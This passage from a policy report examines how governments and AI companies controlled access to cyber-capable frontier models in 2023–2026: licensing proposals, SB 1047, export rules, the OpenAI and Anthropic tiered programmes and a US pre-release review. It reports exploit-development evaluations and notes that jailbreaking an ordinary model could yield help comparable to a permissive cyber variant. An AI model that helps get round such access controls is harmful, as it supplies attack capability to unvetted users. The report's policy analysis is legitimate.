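Some of the companies that would have needed licences supported them. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Senate testimony in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing, as did Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the senators' framework "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. Critics of licensing could take this support as a sign that it would protect established companies from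 newcomers that cannot afford lawyers and test laboratories. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. Their better answer was the narrow scope of the licence, since a company that can pay for one of the largest training runs in the world can also pay for an application. That answer does not work for a licence that also covers facial recognition.

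There were no agreed tests for dangerous capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that officials would have to define key elements of the technology before they could license the companies developing it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that methods for finding dangerous capabilities were at an early stage and relied heavily on the judgement of the people running them. They wanted governments to pay for better tests before imposing strict rules. But they also wanted regulators to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, and those models might well arrive before better tests were ready. A licensing authority without agreed tests has to rely on its own discretion, as the officials who licensed encryption did in the 1990s.

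Speed was another concern, because rules written for one generation of models may be out of date by the next. The paper also warned that premature action could fix bad rules in place. It proposed that technical experts revise the standards regularly, which would help keep them current but would not stop an official from taking six months over one application. However, a regulator that had already licensed a model could act faster in an emergency, just as Rasser's 72-hour review would rely on earlier routine tests.

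An American licence does not bind a developer in another country, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Anderljung and colleagues reported that other groups commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. Meta's LLaMA model spread much faster. In February 2023 Meta shared its weights only with researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The security conditions in a development licence would make theft harder, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed adding export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia. Neither measure would stop a capable foreign laboratory from training its own model. Going by the 2023 figures, a licence might have delayed the spread of a new capability by a year or two.

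### California's SB 1047

Congress did not enact the framework, and the next serious attempt came from California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which dropped the licence but kept a ban on dangerous releases. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to some modified versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut everything down promptly. The developer could not release the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm included weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could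 reasonably find elsewhere.

The developer would have made this judgement itself. The state would have become involved later, through yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and lawsuits. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold.

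The shutdown requirement covered only training runs and copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded. It would still have had to decide before publishing whether the risk was unreasonable. Data-centre operators would have had to identify any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

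Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to its focus on model size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's wording partly supports this objection. A state agency could have revised the computing threshold each year, but the $100 million minimum was written into the statute and could change only with inflation, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law.

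His second objection was that the bill took no account of where people used a model, and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. This is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed, because someone who wants to attack a power station can use a general-purpose chatbot at home, where rules for high-risk workplaces would not apply. Anderljung and colleagues had made much the same point about regulating AI one industry at a time.

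Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble." The state's next law on frontier models, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead.

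### The AI Diffusion Rule

The federal government first tried to control model weights through export law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mostly regulated chips. In the text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful offensive cyber operations. BIS therefore added a new technology classification, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it covered the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them.

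AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have required a licence to send a covered model's weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed approval or denial depending on the destination. Companies with headquarters in a short list of allied countries could have received weights without a licence if they stored them in facilities that met certain security standards. The rule also covered models trained abroad if the data centre used chips under American export controls. When an American cloud company helped a foreign customer train a covered model, it would in most cases have had to ask whether the customer meant to export it.

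Open-weight models were exempt, in line with the general exemption for published technology. Perkins Coie explained that closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were exempt too. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, argued that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic, and put the threshold at roughly twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time. One reason for the exemptions was that a licence cannot keep anyone from weights that are free to download. Oddly, though, a developer needed permission to send weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them to the whole world, even though only publication was certain to be irreversible. Each strong open-weight release would also have freed weaker closed models from control.

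Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it thought would stifle American innovation and damage diplomatic relations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reported that BIS would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

The announcement was only a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release counted as a rule. BIS sent a draft repealing parts of the framework for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). 4E091 therefore remained in the regulations,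 although BIS had promised not to enforce it.

In June 2026, the federal government had no developer licence to revoke and no working export listing for model weights. The law firm Paul, Weiss described the existing rules as "a fabric of executive orders" and export directives, with no overarching set of federal regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that the Commerce Department could in principle have classified Anthropic's models under a number on the control list, but had abandoned the rule meant to supply that number, 4E091. The department sent an is-informed letter instead. Even if 4E091 had been enforceable, it might not have been enough, because it covered weights and Anthropic's foreign customers had only hosted access.

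## Trusted-access programmes for cyber-capable models, February to June 2026

With no federal licence in force, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves in early 2026 who could use their strongest models for security work. Both used the method Shevlane had described, keeping the models on their own servers and checking customers before giving them more access. OpenAI wanted to admit anyone who could pass a check, while Anthropic picked about fifty organisations and asked them to repair the world's most important software first.

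OpenAI started its trusted-access programme on 5 February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work alone for hours or days. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company explained that a filter cannot easily tell defence from attack. Someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. A filter strict enough to stop the intruder also obstructs the programmer, so OpenAI reduced refusals for people who verified their identity and let some teams request an invitation to use more permissive models. Everyone was still forbidden to steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems without permission.

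### OpenAI's tiers

On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security tasks. This version could, for example, search a compiled program for flaws or malware without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), the company named 17 participants in the wider programme. Eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the rest sold security or networking products.

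By 7 May OpenAI had three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared them using a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version refused to write a program that exploited the flaw, and offered safer help such as a scanner. The version for verified defenders wrote the program so that they could check that a repair worked, but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do so and broke into a test server. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. If so, anyone who could jailbreak the ordinary model would get much the same help as an approved user.

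The programme later became part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists who attack systems with permission. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue approval removed the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused, so in practice this kind of work requires Red access.

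Under OpenAI's rules in late November, individuals could apply only for Blue. They had to be at least 18 and have a paid account and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present. OpenAI judges applications on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

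### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began its programme on 7 April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic chose the members, though open-source maintainers could ask to join through an existing scheme. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners would look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, share what they learned where they could, and pay for the model once the credits ran out.

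Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. The plan was to let the people who maintain operating systems, browsers and banking software use that time to find and repair the flaws first.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company chose the new members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, but it could not admit them yet because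 it lacked safeguards good enough for general release and, as far as it knew, so did everyone else.

A week later Anthropic offered Glasswing's members Mythos 5, shortly before the US order took the model offline. In August it began offering the model's results without access to the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so customers cannot ask for an attack. In October Anthropic opened the Mythos models to applicants through three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered only weaker models, and Glasswing's members moved into the highest tier. The two companies' systems now look quite similar, as the table of their current tiers shows.

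| Tier | Who may apply | Permitted work | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Identity; a hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, with permission | Review of the organisation; separate approval for the newest cyber model |
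| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity and account security; decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development, with permission | Proof of professional work; staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids, with permission | In-depth review together with the US government |

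### The evidence for holding Mythos Preview back

Anthropic published most of its evidence on the day of the launch. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a simple set-up in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put the model in a container cut off from the internet, gave it a program and its source code, and asked it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and, if it found a flaw, wrote a report with a demonstration attack. Another copy of the model then filtered out the trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

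Anthropic was more worried by Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than by its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The clearest evidence came from Firefox flaws that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found and Firefox's makers had since repaired. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into a working exploit twice. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in another 29.

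A broader test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 points where a program takes in data. Anthropic graded the worst crash at each point from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to do this, and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. The model also reduced the need for expertise. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

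Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. It published digital fingerprints of its reports on some of the flaws so that it could later prove it had already written those reports. It also hired security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. That is good agreement, but Anthropic paid the reviewers, and they had seen only a small part of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said the model had found.

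Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

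The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of a network with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers. The research group Epoch AI later compared results on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development.

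The tests support Anthropic's concern about exploits, though CMS noted that some people suspected a publicity stunt. They give weaker support for limiting the model to so few people, because Opus 4.6, which could complete half of the simulated attack on average, was already on general sale. The tests also help explain why the companies chose differently. OpenAI believed its existing safeguards were good enough to put its models on general sale, and it gave vetted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic was withholding a model that was much better at writing exploits than anything it sold, so every new member added more risk.

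### How governments got involved

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. His bank was the only one of the six named as a Glasswing partner. Nine days later, OpenAI listed JPMorgan and four of the other five banks as participants in its programme.

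Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had mentioned discussions with officials in its announcement, but no such agreement.

The meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, criticised this for leaving the banks legally exposed. If hackers later breached a bank, shareholders could argue that its directors had ignored a warning from the country's two most senior financial regulators, and neither side could prove what the warning had been. The article proposed that regulators define in advance what justifies such a meeting and give attendees a confidential written summary. This would place little burden on the government and would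 not delay urgent warnings.

On 29 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed a plan by Anthropic to add roughly 70 companies and organisations to Glasswing. The expansion would have brought the total to about 120, according to the *Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026). An official speaking anonymously confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The *Journal* reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* named David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, among those who held this view.

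Anthropic disagreed. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing new members with the government. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies wanted it too.

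The government's objection was as quick as any emergency order, but it had no published trigger, end date or route to review. Anthropic needed no licence to add customers. The government also had a stake in the outcome, because it was competing with the 70 organisations for the same computers. That does not make its concern wrong, but a hospital or power company on the list could not find out whether officials had put security or their own convenience first. The expansion on 2 June was about twice as large as the one officials had opposed. Anthropic said it followed weeks of close work with the government and others.

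Foreign governments depended on the companies for information. In April, CMS, citing Politico, noted that EU officials had largely been left out of discussions about Mythos. OpenAI began briefing the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Government applicants to OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as company applicants.

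### Who gets left out

All of Glasswing's named launch partners had their headquarters in the United States. The list was short, but it can be defended on the grounds that when Google or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries without a partner.

Finding a flaw protects users only if someone fixes it and they install the fix. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities its model had found. By June the company said the difficult part was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Small open-source projects are hit hardest, because volunteers often run them and a model can generate more bug reports in a week than they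 can read. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, though volunteers may need time more than computing power.

Patches also do not fix a badly configured server or a program that one company wrote for itself, so someone has to examine that particular network. At a briefing in April, OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that his company's approach would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools themselves. This is the strongest point in favour of wide access, although OpenAI's Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

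Independent researchers can now get the lower tier from either company, but neither offers its higher tiers to individuals. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) said that Claude blocked his work in the morning and Anthropic approved his application that afternoon. He thought the company looked for public work linked to a specific organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credited discoveries. If he is right, a talented student with nothing published yet will find it much harder to get access than an established professional.

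### What the checks can establish

A passport and a live photograph can confirm an applicant's identity, but not how they will later use the model or whether a network's owner has permitted a test. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely partly on promises and on monitoring approved users. Anthropic generally requires customers in its programme to let it keep records of their requests, with an exception for some organisations' internal work. OpenAI has warned that it may limit access for customers whose requests it cannot see. Monitoring can catch an approved user who starts attacking other people's systems, but perhaps only after the first attack has succeeded.

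The checks can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. Small programmes can also let in people who were not approved. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that a few unauthorised people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Glasswing had about 50 members at the time, but an organisation the size of Microsoft has many employees and contractors.

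Hardware keys protect well against stolen passwords because a remote thief does not have the device. Anthropic also requires customers to replace the digital keys their programs use at least every seven days, and will soon stop accepting such keys even in its lowest tier. These measures do not stop an insider, who has the device and the right to use it, so Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and requires background checks and company-controlled computers. A background check will catch someone with a criminal record, but probably not a first-time offender.

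### Private companies as gatekeepers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell their most powerful models while keeping them from the public. Amazon, Google and Broadcom, all launch partners, had just made deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, but they run so much of the world's software that any sensible list of partners would probably include them. The inclusion of security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks is harder to judge, because they got a tool that many of their smaller competitors could not buy.

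OpenAI presented its programme as the alternative. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, and the company promised clear, objective criteria. That description fits an automated identity check, but it fits the higher tiers less well. Someone at OpenAI has to judge whether those applicants will strengthen cybersecurity in general, which a famous bank will find easier to show than a three-person charity.

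Anthropic replied that wider access had to wait for better safeguards. In April it also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, which would address the conflict of interest more directly. As of December, Anthropic was still making the decisions itself, with the US government also involved for the highest tier.

### A hospital's contractor applies

Suppose a ten-person firm looks after computer security for a medium-sized hospital. The hospital has given the firm written permission to break into the hospital's network and find the weak points before criminals do.

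In May 2026 the firm could have applied to OpenAI and, if approved, used GPT-5.5 to review code, study malware and check patches, but the model would have refused to attack the live network. The firm would have needed GPT-5.5-Cyber to do that, and OpenAI was offering that model in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. A hospital arguably qualifies, but OpenAI would have decided whether the hospital's contractor did.

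Under the current rules, the firm can apply for Daybreak Red. The hospital's letter satisfies the requirement that users test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. However, another rule limits Daybreak to internal use and bars users from extending it to customers. The firm can comply with both rules if its own staff run the model and give the hospital only their report. A careful firm would still ask OpenAI first, or look into OpenAI's separate partner programme for customer-facing work.

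Glasswing would almost certainly have turned the firm away. In April it had few members in healthcare, and most of those Anthropic added in June were organisations where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The hospital would have benefited when its software suppliers issued patches. The firm could have applied for reduced safeguards on Anthropic's weaker Opus models through the *Cyber Use Case* form, which at the time excluded customers with an agreement that Anthropic would keep no record of their requests.

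Since October the firm has had a proper route to access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. It would apply for Red Team Access, and the hospital could not apply on its behalf. A recent credit for discovering a vulnerability would be enough professional evidence. Without that or a recognised accreditation, the firm would have to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks but has been taking longer. To work for clients, the firm would then need a second approval, which takes about another week. The hospital could receive only finished work that the firm's staff had reviewed.

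That is reasonable for a test planned months ahead. If criminals were already inside the network, the hospital's own staff could apply for Defense Access. Anthropic tries to grant it within two days, but ransomware can lock a hospital's records in hours, so the hospital and its contractor would both need approval before an attack began.

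## The US voluntary pre-release review, June to August 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The order also offered the government a role in deciding which models were dangerous enough to hold back and who should get them first, but only for developers that chose to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly been making these decisions alone.

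### How 90 days became 30

The administration had favoured light regulation of AI, but Mythos Preview led officials to reconsider. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. The Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

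Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but called off the signing. Tom's Hardware reported that the abandoned draft asked companies to give the government access to a model for 90 days before any wider release, and that the version he signed in June asked for up to 30 days. The rest of the text seems to have changed little.

The cut mattered to developers. In April Anthropic had expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a 90-day wait could have used up a quarter to half of its lead. The cut also mattered to testers because a first review of a new model, unlike Rasser's 72-hour review, has to include a search for abilities that nobody has thought to ask about.

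### What the order says

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to create a test and a procedure. The Treasury shared the work with the Pentagon, through its electronic intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), and with Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. The departments also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, after consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. This could mean that the NSA director only sets the threshold, or that the director also rules on each model. The order does not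 mention CAISI, which had more experience of testing frontier models for the government, but it requires the departments to consult officials including the director of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The voluntary framework has three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

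The 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public can buy it. A covered model could therefore go first to the government, then to a group like Glasswing's, and later to everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long access may remain restricted to the trusted partners.

The section ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow it. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have by law. Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, and two Anthropic models went offline. The order also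 gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer cannot use it to challenge a designation in court.

### A first attempt with GPT-5.6

Officials began restricting releases before they had finished the framework. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI launched the model on those terms the next day.

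Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled access. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. OpenAI's public statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman also posted that the limited launch was "bad news" and that the company had planned to open access at once.

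The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had called the preview a short-term step while officials worked on the framework (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). No published rule required officials to end the preview by a set date. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

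### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff presented it to companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among the attendees. Other reports also include Google.

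Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework describes a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. A source quoted in another Axios *Scoop* (2026), of 9 September, summed up the definition as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

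This differs considerably from the June order, which provided for a measured threshold for cyber capabilities and made no distinction between closed and open models. Despite the vague wording, the NSA's classified test may still determine which models qualify in practice, but a company without access to the test cannot tell.

The framework's largest gap is that it leaves out open-weight models, whose release is irreversible. It also explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. A voluntary American scheme could have covered American open-weight developers, but it would probably have done little about Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which had no obvious reason to submit their models to the NSA. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that even companies working with open weights did not know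 whether they could submit a model. Some feared that the exemption would hurt them, because customers might prefer a closed model that seemed to have the government's approval.

Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who uses them. These precautions are essential if officials hold their own copies of the weights, since each extra copy adds to the risk of theft. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access during the 30 days, but did not say whose employees it meant. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would address the risk of internal use, as in the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also interrupt the company's research for up to a month. The limit could instead apply to government staff, which is at least as plausible because the order asked for safeguards against insiders and protection of developers'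 intellectual property.

Officials from several agencies will carry out the review. They asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers can then see what customers would get, including the safeguards. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a delay disrupts a planned launch.

### An unpublished rulebook and one known review

The White House decided not to publish the framework. The order required secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the final document, and a month later they were relying largely on memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold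 fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials had told the companies to expect a public event promoting the framework later that month. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

It is also unclear who has joined. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. The government has not named the trusted partners or said whether they can include allied governments.

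OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September, is the only release since August known to have followed a government review. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling it productive and stressing that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." He did not say whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the review took or what it found. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, does not mention the review.

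OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That order fits the framework, but the public record does not show that the government's review changed anything. OpenAI had been giving vetted customers its cyber models first since the spring, and it had slowed Astra's release on its own initiative to add safety tests.

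Anthropic and the US government may have jointly selected partners for Mythos 5.1 under the voluntary review, though they could equally have had a separate arrangement. According to the technology site tbreak, Anthropic at first offered the model only to American organisations and was coordinating with the government to give access to other organisations in the US and abroad.

### Can a developer refuse?

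Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. He is right that the scheme, as written, cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. Developers may decline to submit a model, or submit one and ignore the reviewers' advice, and the order sets no penalty for either.

Others complain that the scheme is too strong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees. The center argues that companies will treat every request as an order because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks of Anthropic's case and complied, although Altman plainly did not want to.

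The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence for this second view, but it is only one case. OpenAI might have accepted a short preview without any threat, since it later delayed Astra by its own choice. Foreign developers and those that publish their weights also have much less to lose by refusing than a large American company that sells to the government and hosts its own models. The review therefore reaches mainly the companies whose models someone could still switch off after release.

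Informal pressure, where it works, lacks safeguards that a real licence could include. If a company agrees to an informal request, a court may have no formal decision to examine, and officials need not give reasons or set an end date. The Center for American Progress worries about hypothetical abuses, such as a president quietly holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's, or giving only one political party early access. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to provide that power and require disclosure and judicial review.

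A review that cannot block a release may still be useful later. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order builds the government test that a workable mandatory system would need, one that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The review's results could also supply the earlier tests that Rasser's emergency review relies on. These benefits depend on developers submitting their models and on the test being good.

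### Can anyone check a secret threshold?

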